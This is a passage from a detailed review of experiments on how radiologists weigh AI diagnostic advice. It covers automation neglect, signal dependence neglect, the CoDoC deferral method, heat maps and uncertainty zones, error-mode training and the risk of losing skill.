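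Automation neglect reduces the benefit of good advice, but it can't by itself explain why advice did harm. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a finding at 30% and the AI's score should raise it to 63%. A radiologist with a b of 0.26, who gives full weight to their own opinion (d = 1), moves only to 38%, which is too low but still better than 30%. Underweighting always leaves readers between their initial estimate and the correct one, so if the advice changes their decision, an ideal reader would have changed it too.

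The second error, signal dependence neglect, is to use the evidence ratio for patients in general. The ideal reader instead considers how surprising the AI's score is for an X-ray that looks like the one being read, because the AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray and the score partly repeats what the radiologist has already seen.

In a hypothetical case, a radiologist sees a faint shadow, and 30 of every 100 patients with such a shadow have the finding. The AI gives a middling score.

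| Patients who get a middling AI score | With the finding | Without the finding | Evidence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among 1,000 patients in general | 60 of 150 (40%) | 85 of 850 (10%) | 4 |
| Among 100 patients with this faint shadow | 6 of 30 (20%) | 28 of 70 (40%) | 0.5 |

A middling score is a warning for patients in general, because most healthy people score low, but it is mildly reassuring for patients with this shadow, because those who have the finding usually score high. The correct probability is 6 in 34, or 18%. A radiologist who gives the general ratio full weight arrives at 63%. Even at a weight of 0.26, the result is 38%, so the radiologist has raised the estimate when the score should have lowered it.

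This is enough to reverse a decision. The median participant treated a missed finding as twice as bad as a false alarm, which means ordering follow-up whenever the probability exceeds one in three. Without the AI, our radiologist would have put the probability at 30% and correctly left this patient alone, but with it the radiologist orders an unnecessary follow-up.

The same pattern appeared in the experiment. In 22.5% of readings, signal dependence neglect would push the radiologist in the wrong direction, and the AI increased the average distance from the experts by 0.042. In another 25.1%, it would push in the right direction without going too far, and the distance fell by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, the direction was right but the push could be too strong, and the distance rose by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, these gains and losses almost cancel out.

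The evidence for signal dependence neglect is stronger than the evidence for automation neglect. People are often bad at expressing certainty as a number, so Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis after converting the radiologists' unaided probabilities into the rates at which the experts confirmed the finding. The estimated weight on the AI's prediction (b) rose to 0.60, and the weight on the radiologists' own assessment (d) fell to 0.64. With the weights nearly equal, most of the radiologists' apparent preference for their own opinion disappeared. The version of the model with signal dependence neglect still fitted best. However, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also reports automation neglect, in a separate experiment on AI recommendations.

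### How neglect and bias can both be true

In the experiments with wrong AI answers, following the AI led radiologists to make errors they would otherwise have avoided. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study seem to have given the AI too little weight. These results are compatible, because the same radiologist can make both mistakes.

Suppose a radiologist gives the AI a weight of 0.26 and orders follow-up when the estimated chance of cancer is above one in three. Two patients both have cancer, and for simplicity the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's.

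| | AI misses the cancer | AI detects the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's probability without AI | 40% | 10% |
| Evidence ratio of the AI's score | 1/10 | 10 |
| Radiologist's probability with AI | 27% | 17% |
| Ideal reader's probability with AI | 6% | 53% |

The radiologist gives the AI's prediction the same weight for both patients. Without the AI, the radiologist would have followed up the first patient, but with it does not. In an experiment on the AI's errors, this would be classed as automation bias. With the second patient, the radiologist ignores a warning that should have prompted follow-up, which is automation neglect.

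The ideal reader also misses the first cancer, and with more confidence. Anyone who gives a usually reliable AI any weight will do worse on the cases it gets wrong. The fall from 71% to 39% in Taib and colleagues' experiment shows that the AI influenced the readers, but not that they gave it too much weight in general. To judge that, researchers need to measure the readers' performance across an ordinary mix of cases. The AI was wrong on nearly half of the mammograms in that experiment, so it deserved much less weight than it would in a clinic.

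The form of the output probably matters too. Agarwal and colleagues gave a number for every finding, so their radiologists never had to interpret a missing mark. Hospital records are consistent with the idea that radiologists question positive results more than negative ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines 389 radiologists' readings of 117,063 CT scans for clots in the lung's arteries. They agreed with the AI on 97% of the scans it classified as negative and 84% of those it classified as positive. This is weak evidence of bias, though, because negative results are usually right when most patients have no clot. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and fewer later, which could reflect either learning or growing automation bias.

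Double counting is another possible link. A radiologist who treats a suspicious shadow and the AI alarm it caused as two separate warnings becomes too confident, even if they give the AI little weight.

### Who gains from seeing the predictions

Averages also hide differences between radiologists. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 48% of the radiologists did better with AI on the two main findings. A hospital that knew which radiologists would benefit could show the predictions only to them.

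Yu and colleagues (2024) tried to identify which radiologists gain from AI, using data on 140 of the radiologists and 15 findings. The AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from a 1.4-point decrease to a 1.3-point increase on a scale from 0 to 100. Years of experience, a specialty in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who gained, either separately or together. Neither did the radiologist's accuracy without AI.

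This seems to conflict with Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment, where experienced readers were harder to mislead. But the gain from AI also depends on radiologists accepting its correct advice, and experienced radiologists who resist its errors may be just as likely to resist its corrections.

Yu and colleagues also had to guard against regression to the mean. A radiologist who happens to read a case badly without AI will probably do better on a second reading, whether or not the AI helps. If researchers use the same readings to measure both skill and improvement, weak readers will seem to benefit most. When Yu and colleagues measured the two on separate cases, this pattern disappeared.

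Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, returned to the question with all 227 radiologists and added a second trait, calibration. Radiologists are well calibrated if their average confidence matches their accuracy, for example if they are 90% sure on average and right 90% of the time. Better-calibrated radiologists gained more from AI than others who were equally accurate, and less accurate radiologists gained more than others who were equally calibrated. A difference of one standard deviation in calibration corresponded to a difference of about 0.5 percentage points in the accuracy gained, and the same difference in skill to about 0.7. Both are large compared with the average gain of 0.52 points, from 90.09% to 90.61%.

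Martin's result makes sense, because a radiologist who knows when their own opinion is unreliable also knows when to listen to the AI. But the result is fragile, since neither association was statistically significant in a subset meant to match Yu and colleagues' 140 radiologists. The data also can't show that improving a radiologist's calibration would increase their gain from AI.

### Giving each case to one reader

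If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's prediction with their own reading, a hospital could stop asking them to do it. For each AI score, Agarwal and colleagues worked out whether it was best to use the AI alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the AI's prediction. They assumed that a radiologist's time cost $10 per case and the AI was free, and they varied the cost of a missed finding.

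For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take part in more cases, up to about 51%, and read most of those without the AI. Compared with having radiologists read everything alone, the most accurate division reduced the harm from errors and saved $4.90 per case. Where seeing the AI's prediction improved radiologists' readings, the AI alone did better still. Where the AI was uncertain, unaided radiologists did better than either the AI or radiologists who saw its prediction.

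With ideal readers, many more cases would go to a radiologist with the AI's prediction. Some would still go to the AI alone because the radiologist's opinion could not change the decision. Even if a missed finding cost $10,000, this would apply to 21% of cases.

These shares come from a 2019 model and would change with a better one. The analysis also treats one finding at a time, while a radiologist who opens a chest X-ray checks for everything. Suppose the AI could assess each of two findings without a radiologist in half of all X-rays, and the two halves were unrelated. It could assess both findings in only a quarter of the X-rays. A radiologist would still have to open the other three-quarters, so the time saved would be much smaller than it looks when each finding is considered separately.

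A more elaborate rule has performed only slightly better. In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), a program chose among the same three options for 159 of the radiologists, using the X-ray itself as well as the AI's probability. When human time was treated as free, the program scored 0.025 higher than the best single option on a scale from 0 to 1 measuring closeness to the experts. As the price of human time rose, the program eventually sent every case to the AI.

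### CoDoC, a rule that learns when to defer

Agarwal and colleagues derived their rule from an experiment. A hospital would need one for its own software and staff. The best-known method is CoDoC, which researchers at Google and DeepMind published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, describe it in an earlier version of the paper. CoDoC works as an add-on to an existing product and needs neither the images nor access to the product's inner workings. It has four steps:

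1. The hospital collects past cases with three facts about each: the AI's score from 0 to 1, the clinician's reading and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy.
2. CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinician are right at each score, separately for diseased and healthy patients. It smooths these estimates, because a few hundred cases may include only a handful of cancers.
3. The hospital chooses how to trade sensitivity against specificity. CoDoC then finds the range of scores where the clinician is the better bet.
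4. When a new patient's score falls in that range, a clinician reads the image without the AI. Otherwise, the AI's answer stands.

The smoothing in the second step matters most when data are scarce. With few cancers, many ranges fit the past cases equally well, and some work badly on new patients. In one American dataset, CoDoC had only 26 cancers to learn from and still raised specificity from the radiologists' 84.5% to 90.9% at the same sensitivity.

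Its main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. British screening uses two readers, with a third to settle disagreements. The researchers used the recorded decisions to see what would have happened under CoDoC.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
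| Usual double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| AI or first reader, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| AI or first reader, set for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% | 0.34 |
| AI or double reading, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

The last row is the strongest result, with slightly better accuracy than double reading for a third of the work. DeepMind's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* gives a headline figure of 25% fewer false positives, although the specificities in the table imply a cut of about 20%. Dvijotham and colleagues call the fourth row superior to double reading, but its sensitivity is about three percentage points lower, which means roughly 13 more of the 414 cancers were missed. They counted sensitivity as preserved if their statistical test ruled out a loss of more than five points, which is a generous allowance in cancer screening.

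CoDoC also becomes less useful as AI improves, because deferring to the clinician doesn't help once the AI is better than the clinician at nearly every score it gives. Dvijotham and colleagues tried CoDoC with five commercial products that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Bangladesh. It raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of them but did not help the two most accurate. Even when the researchers fitted the rule to the test answers, it barely improved on those two products.

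These results all come from a simulation using old readings, and Google funded the work. Clinicians made those readings during routine work, before anyone was selecting cases for them. A radiologist who knows that the AI has handled the easy cases may read the rest differently, and reading only difficult mammograms all day could be more tiring. Trials of AI triage in breast screening can test this with real patients.

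### Dividing the task instead of the caseload

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since argued more broadly for separating the roles of AI and radiologists. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), their editorial in *Radiology* proposes three models. In the AI-first model, software does preparatory work, such as summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In the doctor-first model, the radiologist reads the scan, and the software writes the report and suggests follow-up. In the case allocation model, the AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

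Only case allocation resembles CoDoC. The first two models divide the work within a case, so the radiologist does not have to weigh a second opinion on the image. This avoids the problem that Agarwal and colleagues measured, but it gives up the second opinion. The separation may also be incomplete, because a summary that leaves out a previous cancer could influence the reading as much as a wrong probability.

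Rajpurkar and Topol expect hospitals to combine these ways of dividing the work. A trauma centre might let AI review chest X-rays first overnight, but have doctors read them first when the centre is teaching trainees. Rajpurkar and Topol mainly argue for pilot programmes rather than report results, and they call for hospitals to measure accuracy, speed and patient outcomes and publish the findings. They also want a new form of clinical certification for AI, because they think judging how a product works within a hospital's routine goes beyond the FDA's usual role.

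### Errors in cases that nobody reads

The most serious objection to dividing the caseload is that nobody checks the cases the AI decides alone. In the British simulation, the version that deferred to double reading would have left about two-thirds of the mammograms without a human reader.

Deferral protects patients only from errors that come with an uncertain score. The AI's confidence doesn't have to be accurate, because CoDoC learns from past cases how often the AI is right at each score. But if the AI's wrong answers get the same scores as its right ones, no rule based on scores can separate them. General-purpose chatbots that make wrong diagnoses with high confidence would be poor candidates for deferral.

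Co-piloting keeps a person on every case, but the benefit may be smaller than it sounds. When Taib and colleagues' readers saw the AI's output, the share of its missed cancers that they found fell by nearly half. If the AI cleared the same mammograms without a reader, however, none of those cancers would be found. The choice is therefore between a weakened human check on every case and a full-strength one on some, and the better option depends on how often the AI is wrong when it is confident.

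A case that no radiologist reads can also contain a disease that the software was not designed to find. Dvijotham and colleagues concede this about tuberculosis screening, where a radiologist might notice other lung disease that the products do not detect.

The rule can also go out of date. The British and American mammography model became less accurate when Dvijotham and colleagues applied it to an American clinic that was new to it. After they retuned CoDoC on past cases from the clinic, it matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 50.0% and raised specificity from 88.0% to 91.2%. But retuning needs human readings across the whole range of scores. Once the AI clears the low-scoring cases alone, the hospital stops producing human readings of those cases unless it keeps sending a random sample to radiologists.

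Cases that go to a radiologist alone also lose a safeguard. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists did better on average without an uncertain prediction, but in some of those cases the AI would have flagged something they had missed. Showing the AI's answer only after the radiologist has recorded a diagnosis, as Amoei and colleagues propose, would restore the safeguard, but it takes more human time, which deferral is meant to save.

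### Fixing the weighing instead

The case for dividing the work depends on radiologists continuing to weigh AI predictions badly. Agarwal and colleagues state this condition and leave open whether training or experience could correct the problem. The preparation taught participants how accurate the AI was, but not how to combine its predictions with their own opinions. Participants also had little practice with the tool, although about 60% had used other AI tools before.

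Correcting automation neglect without also correcting signal dependence neglect could be worse than correcting neither. Automation neglect looks like the easier of the two to correct, since a radiologist who learns that the AI is usually right can move further towards it. In the example of the faint shadow, the right answer was 18%. The radiologist who underweighted the AI ended at 38%, and one who had learned only to give it full weight would end at 63%.

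To correct signal dependence neglect, radiologists would have to learn how the meaning of a score depends on the X-ray's appearance. For example, a middling score is worrying when the lungs look clear but may be reassuring when they do not. Radiologists could learn this only from many cases with known diagnoses, and might have to relearn it after a software update.

Software could weigh the two predictions instead. The radiologist would enter a probability before seeing the AI's, and a formula would combine them, as in the calculation that scored 0.88 against the AI's 0.85. This would remove the need to weigh them by intuition, but the radiologist would no longer make the final decision. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that people may respond strategically. A radiologist who is convinced that a patient has pneumonia, and expects the formula to dilute that opinion, could enter 99% instead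 of 80%.

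## Experiments on making radiologists aware of AI errors

If radiologists weigh AI predictions badly, one remedy is to tell them more about how the AI goes wrong. Researchers have tried giving radiologists the AI's past scores, warning them about AI in general, showing the basis for each answer and marking uncertain answers. Controlled tests of teaching radiologists what kinds of error a particular product makes are much harder to find, although co-piloting depends most on that knowledge.

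These kinds of information differ in how much they reveal about the case on the screen. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases. The odds of an error in any one case are 1 to 9, so an override is more likely to be right than wrong only if the radiologist has evidence that multiplies those odds by more than 9. Now suppose the patient moved in 10% of the scans, and the AI errs on 30% of those. On these scans the odds start at 3 to 7, so evidence that multiplies them by 2.4 is enough. On the other scans the AI errs only 7.8% of the time, so the evidence has to multiply the odds by about 12.

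A radiologist who knows about the movement problem should therefore override the AI more readily on scans with movement and less readily on the rest. A general warning that AI makes mistakes makes radiologists more willing to override it on every scan, which could lead to more overrides on weak evidence. Specific knowledge can also lead to wrong overrides if the radiologist relies on it too much, because the AI is still right on 70% of the scans with movement.

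### Showing radiologists their scores

In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked eight practising radiologists from the United States, Turkey and Italy to look for significant prostate cancer on MRI scans. The AI gave a yes-or-no answer for each patient and outlined any suspected tumour. Biopsies supplied the true diagnoses. In the first study, of 75 patients, the radiologists recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then kept or changed their diagnosis.

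The second study began at least 30 days later. Each radiologist first saw a page showing their own accuracy, sensitivity and specificity before and after the AI's advice, the AI's scores, and how often changing their mind had helped or hurt. They had to answer a question about the page before continuing. They then read 100 scans, half of them from the first study, with the AI's answer on the screen from the start.

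The scores gave the radiologists good reason to trust the AI more. In the first study, the AI was right on 69.3% of patients, while the radiologists averaged 63.2% alone and 66.2% after seeing its answers. But on the 50 repeated scans, their accuracy was 65.7% before the feedback and 64.7% after it, compared with 70.0% for the AI. None of the measures changed significantly.

The appendix breaks the decisions down far enough to show what happened to the overrides.

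| All radiologists together | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| AI's wrong answers that they overrode | 64 of 184 (35%) | 61 of 192 (32%) |
| AI's right answers that they overrode | 83 of 416 (20%) | 112 of 608 (18%) |
| Share of overrides that were right | 44% | 35% |
| AI's accuracy | 69.3% | 76.0% |
| Radiologists' final accuracy | 66.2% | 69.6% |

After the feedback, the radiologists overrode slightly smaller shares of both the AI's wrong answers and its right ones, but they did not become better at choosing when to reject them. In both studies fewer than half of the overrides were right, so on balance the overrides made the answers worse. The share that were right fell from 44% to 35%, partly because the AI made fewer errors on the second set of scans.

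The experiment can't isolate the effect of the scores, because the radiologists also saw the AI's answers earlier in the second study and there was no comparison group without feedback. With eight readers, it could also have missed a small benefit. It is better evidence that knowing the AI's average accuracy is not enough to close the gap.

The radiologists had some ability to tell good advice from bad. In the first study, the AI contradicted their first diagnosis 181 times. They switched to its answer in 27% of the cases where it was right and 11% of those where it was wrong. But they seldom switched, so they kept 80 wrong diagnoses that the AI would have corrected.

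Chen and colleagues conclude that people are better at catching the AI's false alarms than its misses. In the second study, the radiologists corrected 46 of 160 false alarms (29%) and 15 of 32 misses (47%), so they corrected more false alarms but a smaller share of them. The 32 chances to correct a miss came from only four patients, each read by eight radiologists, which is too few to support a conclusion either way.

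The scores do not seem to have changed the radiologists' opinion of the AI. They rated its accuracy at 2.4 out of 5 after the first study and 2.1 after the second, although the feedback had shown that it outperformed them on average. They also thought it did badly in the transition zone (the inner part of the prostate), relied too much on one type of MRI image and handled poor-quality images worse than people did.

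If those beliefs are right, radiologists can use them to judge on which scans to doubt the AI. A page of overall scores can't confirm or correct them. The AI's accuracy by tumour location and image quality would have been more useful. A single page of averages is also a weak form of the continuous feedback that the radiologist Pascal Baltzer recommends in an editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging.

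Pooling several radiologists' decisions worked better than feedback, at least in the first study. *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* reports that a majority vote of the eight assisted radiologists in that study was right on 73.3% of patients, compared with 69.3% for the AI. In the second study, the vote was right on 75.0%, slightly below the AI. Few hospitals could have eight radiologists read every scan.

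### Warning them about AI in general

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, tested the effect of general caution about AI. They gave 92 radiologists 15 mammograms with invented AI suggestions, one for each breast, and made 8 of the 30 wrong. In one part of the experiment, some radiologists first watched a video about the pitfalls and limitations of medical AI, while others watched one about its potential, one that covered both, or no video.

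The videos made no significant difference to the radiologists' errors. Across the experiment, the radiologists chose the right category for 78% of breasts when the AI's suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. When they disagreed with the AI, they were right only 30% of the time.

The researchers could have missed a modest effect, because they divided the 92 radiologists among seven groups of about 13. More than half of the participants read fewer than ten mammograms a week, so specialists might respond differently. The group that saw the warning made no more errors than the others, so the result doesn't support the fear that general warnings backfire. The warning may have been too general to help, since radiologists can't learn from a video about the limits of AI which eight of the 30 suggestions to doubt.

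### Showing the basis for an answer

An explanation comes with each case, so in principle it can expose an error in that case. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also tested explanations, giving some radiologists a heat map and others a heat map plus a chart of features, such as the shape and margin of a mass. Neither reduced errors significantly. The radiologists opened the heat map in 83% of cases but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the chart would help someone who read it.

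RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes a larger experiment that compared two kinds of AI explanation. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues recruited 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, and gave each one eight chest X-rays. The physicians looked at each X-ray alone before a simulated AI offered a diagnosis, which was right three-quarters of the time. To explain its diagnosis, the AI either drew a box around the region that supported it or showed similar X-rays from past patients. It also displayed a confidence level.

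| Physicians' accuracy | Box on the image | Similar past cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI's advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI's advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes helped when the advice was right, but when it was wrong, the small difference between the two explanations could easily be due to chance. With advice that is right three-quarters of the time, these rates give an overall accuracy of 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with past cases. The AI alone would score 75%, so even with the better explanation, physicians only matched it.

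Physicians also agreed or disagreed with the AI more quickly when it drew a box, whether or not its advice was right. The researchers treat this speed as a rough measure of trust without checking. A box makes the suspected abnormality easy to find, but a shadow inside it may look just as convincing when the diagnosis is wrong. Similar past cases could in theory reveal a mismatch, but here they did not measurably help physicians catch errors. Every physician received one of the two explanations, so we can't tell from this comparison whether either is better than none.

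Heat maps did much better in *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, an experiment that Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues published in *European Radiology* in 2026. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read them first without AI, then with the AI's recommended BI-RADS category, and finally with both the category and a heat map of the regions that most influenced the AI. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category.

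The radiologists saw some recommendations before forming an opinion and others afterwards. When an altered recommendation came first, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without heat maps and 17.8% with them. When it came second, they abandoned a correct first opinion for it in 33.9% of cases without heat maps and 17.2% with them. The researchers' adjusted estimate of the benefit is smaller. The odds ratio when the AI came first was 0.56, which would lower 36% to about 24%.

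The experiment varied whether radiologists saw a heat map, and the heat maps made errors less persuasive. The claim in the article's headline, that AI can make an error more persuasive, comes from Pesapane's remark that a confident algorithm can have that effect. The experiment did not measure this.

Heat maps might not work as well in a clinic, for two reasons. The session with heat maps came last, so the radiologists had already seen every mammogram twice and may have learned to distrust the recommendations. The errors may also have been unusually easy to spot, because the researchers altered the category but presumably kept the heat map from the original analysis. A radiologist could then notice that a high category did not fit a nearly blank map. When real software errs, the same faulty analysis produces both the category and the map, so the two are more likely to agree.

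Other results with heat maps have been less encouraging. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants' accuracy fell when they saw a heat map, then rose again when they also saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage. Accuracy may have fallen because a heat map alone shows where the AI found something important but not what it found.

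The Seoul experiment on chest diagnoses found that better written explanations made readers more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Radiologists probably need to be able to check the explanation against something the AI did not produce. If the AI draws a box around a supposed collapsed lung, the radiologist can check whether the edge of the lung is visible there. There is much less to check when the box surrounds a vague shadow labelled "pneumonia".

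### Marking the uncertain answers

After his mammogram experiment, Dratsch suggested displaying a probability with each AI output, RSNA reported in 2023. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes a newer system that Manisha Bahl, a breast radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, and her colleagues presented at the RSNA meeting that ended on 3 December 2026. It sorts mammograms into three zones. The AI's positive answers are reliable in the rule-in zone, and its negative answers are reliable in the rule-out zone. In the uncertain zone, radiologists should rely on their own assessment.

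The table gives the main results. Negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct.

| | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided reading | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| Standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| AI with three zones | 95% | 94.6% |

Specificity did not differ significantly. These gains would be remarkable for radiologists, but it is unclear whether the last two rows describe radiologists using the AI or the AI alone. The presentation's title, *Uncertainty-aware AI guidance improves mammography screening interpretation*, suggests they describe radiologists using the AI. Hall's article refers to "AI assessments", does not give the number of readers or cases, and reports a sensitivity of 93% in its summary.

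If the figures describe the AI alone, its sensitivity could rise without anyone finding another cancer. Suppose an AI detects 73 of 100 cancers. The system then moves 25 of the cancers, including 23 that the AI missed, to the uncertain zone. The AI detected 71 of the other 75, so its sensitivity rises from 73% to 95%. Identifying the difficult cases is useful, but a radiologist still has to find the 23 missed cancers. To measure the effect on radiologists, researchers have to count their final decisions in all three zones.

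The test set must also have contained far more cancer than ordinary screening, because the readers in the German example had a negative predictive value of 99.8%. Bahl calls for larger reader studies and tests in more varied screening populations.

Of all these displays, the one with three zones comes closest to showing radiologists which AI answers to doubt. Like deferral, it is weak when the AI is confidently wrong, in this case when a cancer is placed in the rule-out zone. Pesapane's remark about persuasive errors would apply to these cases, and testing it would require enough of them to measure how many of the cancers radiologists still find.

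### Teaching the error modes

Another approach is to teach radiologists, before they use a particular AI, to recognise the cases on which it tends to fail. Neither the briefing in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment nor Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' warning video did this.

The closest test, *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), comes from outside radiology. It examined whether people who learn a language model's failure patterns can predict which questions it will get wrong. Teaching improved their predictions in 10 subjects and made them worse in 4. The researchers suggest that some descriptions of the failure patterns were harder than others to match to actual questions.

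Radiologists would face the same difficulty. They could easily apply a warning that the AI is unreliable if the patient moved, because movement blurs the whole scan. A warning that it misses small, faint nodules is much harder to apply, because a radiologist has to find the nodule before knowing that the warning is relevant, so the warning is only general advice to search every scan more carefully. Teaching should therefore help most with errors that tend to occur when something easily visible is on the scan, such as a chest drain or a surgical clip.

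The same work measures how well people predict the model's errors, not their accuracy when working with it. This measure would be useful in radiology too. If radiologists still can't predict the AI's errors after training, the teaching has failed. If they can but their diagnoses don't improve, the problem is how they use that knowledge. A good experiment would compare radiologists who know the kinds of errors the product makes with others who have only heard a general warning, and would count correct and incorrect overrides separately.

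There are many proposals for making radiologists aware of AI errors. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, wants trainees to encounter AI failures and discuss cases that the AI got wrong. Pesapane wants them to learn how a model fails in the local population and how it affects their own perception. But Wu also says that educators still need to study whether such changes work. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* also says that direct evidence from breast imaging is limited for some of the biases it discusses.

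The most detailed proposals are in *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), written by a group of eye doctors and Lufthansa flight safety staff. The paper cites the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in San Francisco, in which the pilots relied on an automatic throttle without realising that they had set it up wrongly. European rules require pilots to do 48 hours of simulator training every three years. The paper proposes that clinicians train on simulated scenarios in which the AI fails, to practise deciding when to trust, question and override it, and then have a structured discussion.

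Past scans with planted AI errors would suit this training well, because the instructor knows the right answer and no patient is at risk. However, trainees may also learn the simulator's error rate. If the AI fails in 30% of the practice cases, a trainee may come to expect that rate and override the AI on evidence that multiplies the odds of an error only 2.4 times. For a product that errs 5% of the time, the evidence has to multiply those odds by more than 19 to make an error more likely than not. Instructors could limit this problem by telling trainees the product's real error rate and including long runs of cases in which the AI is right.

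Aviation also has an advantage that radiology may not be able to copy. Ong and colleagues point out that an automatic landing system has specified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, beyond which pilots may not use it. A pilot can read the wind speed from an instrument, but few AI products have limits that are so easy to check. Ong and colleagues consider it an open question whether developers can build comparable limits into generative models.

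### Unaided practice and loss of skill

Knowing how AI fails is of little use to a radiologist who can no longer read scans without it. Ong and colleagues describe evidence of such a decline in colonoscopy, a procedure in which doctors search the bowel with a camera. When endoscopists who regularly worked with AI no longer had it, their detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, fell by 6.0 percentage points. Ong and colleagues call this a "potential dependency effect". It is unknown whether radiologists would lose as much, since an endoscopist has to steer the camera and search a moving image, while a radiologist can return to a stored one.

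For trainees, Wu is more worried about "never-skilling", which means never developing a skill. If the AI does the difficult part of each case from the start, trainees have fewer chances to make mistakes and learn why they were wrong.

The largest experiment on this question had the opposite result. He, Li and colleagues (2025, *Tool and Trainer?*) taught 576 medical novices at a Chinese teaching hospital to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. In the first of two studies, they randomly assigned novices to have AI assistance during training, the diagnostic task, both or neither. Those who trained with AI were more accurate afterwards, even when they worked without it. In the second study, novices who had AI help with earlier cases did better on later cases without it.

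One explanation is that the AI showed the novices examples of what to look for, along with the likely diagnosis. Beginners don't know which features matter, so they may learn little from searching unaided. The experiment doesn't show what happens to qualified radiologists, who already have the skill and could lose it through years of disuse. It also tested one well-defined diagnosis, whereas a radiologist has to notice whatever is on the scan.

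He and colleagues found that novices who had AI help during training made the same errors as one another more often than novices who had it during the task. A department whose radiologists all learned from the same AI might therefore gain less from double reading. In the second study, however, early help with the diagnostic task made later errors less alike, so the timing of the help seems to matter.

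Smaller studies of teaching with AI have had mixed results. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026), junior radiologists who learned to recognise cleft lips and palates on ultrasound with an AI's help averaged 97.12% on a set of 100 cases, compared with 95.81% for those taught without it. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* describes an experiment in which AI-based training on 100 practice images helped students find hip fractures, and another in which training on only 15 images made no significant difference to students' reading of chest X-rays.

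Many proposals would have radiologists read each scan before seeing the AI's answer, which keeps their skill in use and records their unaided opinion. The evidence that this also protects against wrong advice is weak. In Pesapane and colleagues' study, radiologists followed altered recommendations about as often when they had read the mammogram first, although the two measures are not quite equivalent. In Chen and colleagues' study, radiologists were similarly accurate on the repeated scans in either order. Reading first took them a median of 145 seconds per scan, versus 116 when they saw the AI's answer from the start.

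Ong and colleagues would also set a minimum amount of work without AI, impose occasional "surprise breaks" from it, and use the results to check each clinician's unaided performance. Britain already benchmarks the people who grade eye photographs in its diabetes screening programme. In cancer screening, routine cases would make a poor benchmark because so few patients have the disease. At 8 cancers per 1,000 women, a radiologist who read 500 mammograms a year without AI would see about four cancers. A fall in sensitivity from 75% to 50% would mean finding two of them instead of three, which could easily happen by chance. A test set of past mammograms with 100 cancers would show the difference clearly, but radiologists who know they are being tested may search more carefully than they do at work.

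## Experiments in which the radiologist directs the AI

A radiologist who suspects that the AI has made an error on a scan can usually only accept its answer or override it. A third option would be to redirect the AI by giving it new input and having it analyse the case again.

A better answer from the AI does not necessarily help the patient. Clicking on cancers that Transpara had left unmarked often produced a score, but human readers had already found those cancers. Redirection improves the diagnosis only if the new answer gives radiologists information they did not have, for example that a spot they were about to dismiss looks suspicious. Most of the experiments measure the AI's new answer but not what radiologists do with it.

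### What the radiologist's input changes

The methods tested so far do not retrain the model, so a correction affects only the current case. They differ in where the radiologist's input enters the calculation.

Clicks are a common way to correct outlines. In *Human and AI collaboration for pulmonary nodule segmentation*, Dong, Chi and colleagues (2026) built a tool called Hi-Seg on the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose program for outlining objects. SAM first converts the image into numerical features, a slow step that Hi-Seg runs once, storing the result. The user left-clicks a spot to include it in the outline or right-clicks to exclude it. SAM then computes a new outline from the stored features, the clicks and its previous outline. Because the features stay the same, a click can't restore a faint edge that they failed to capture.

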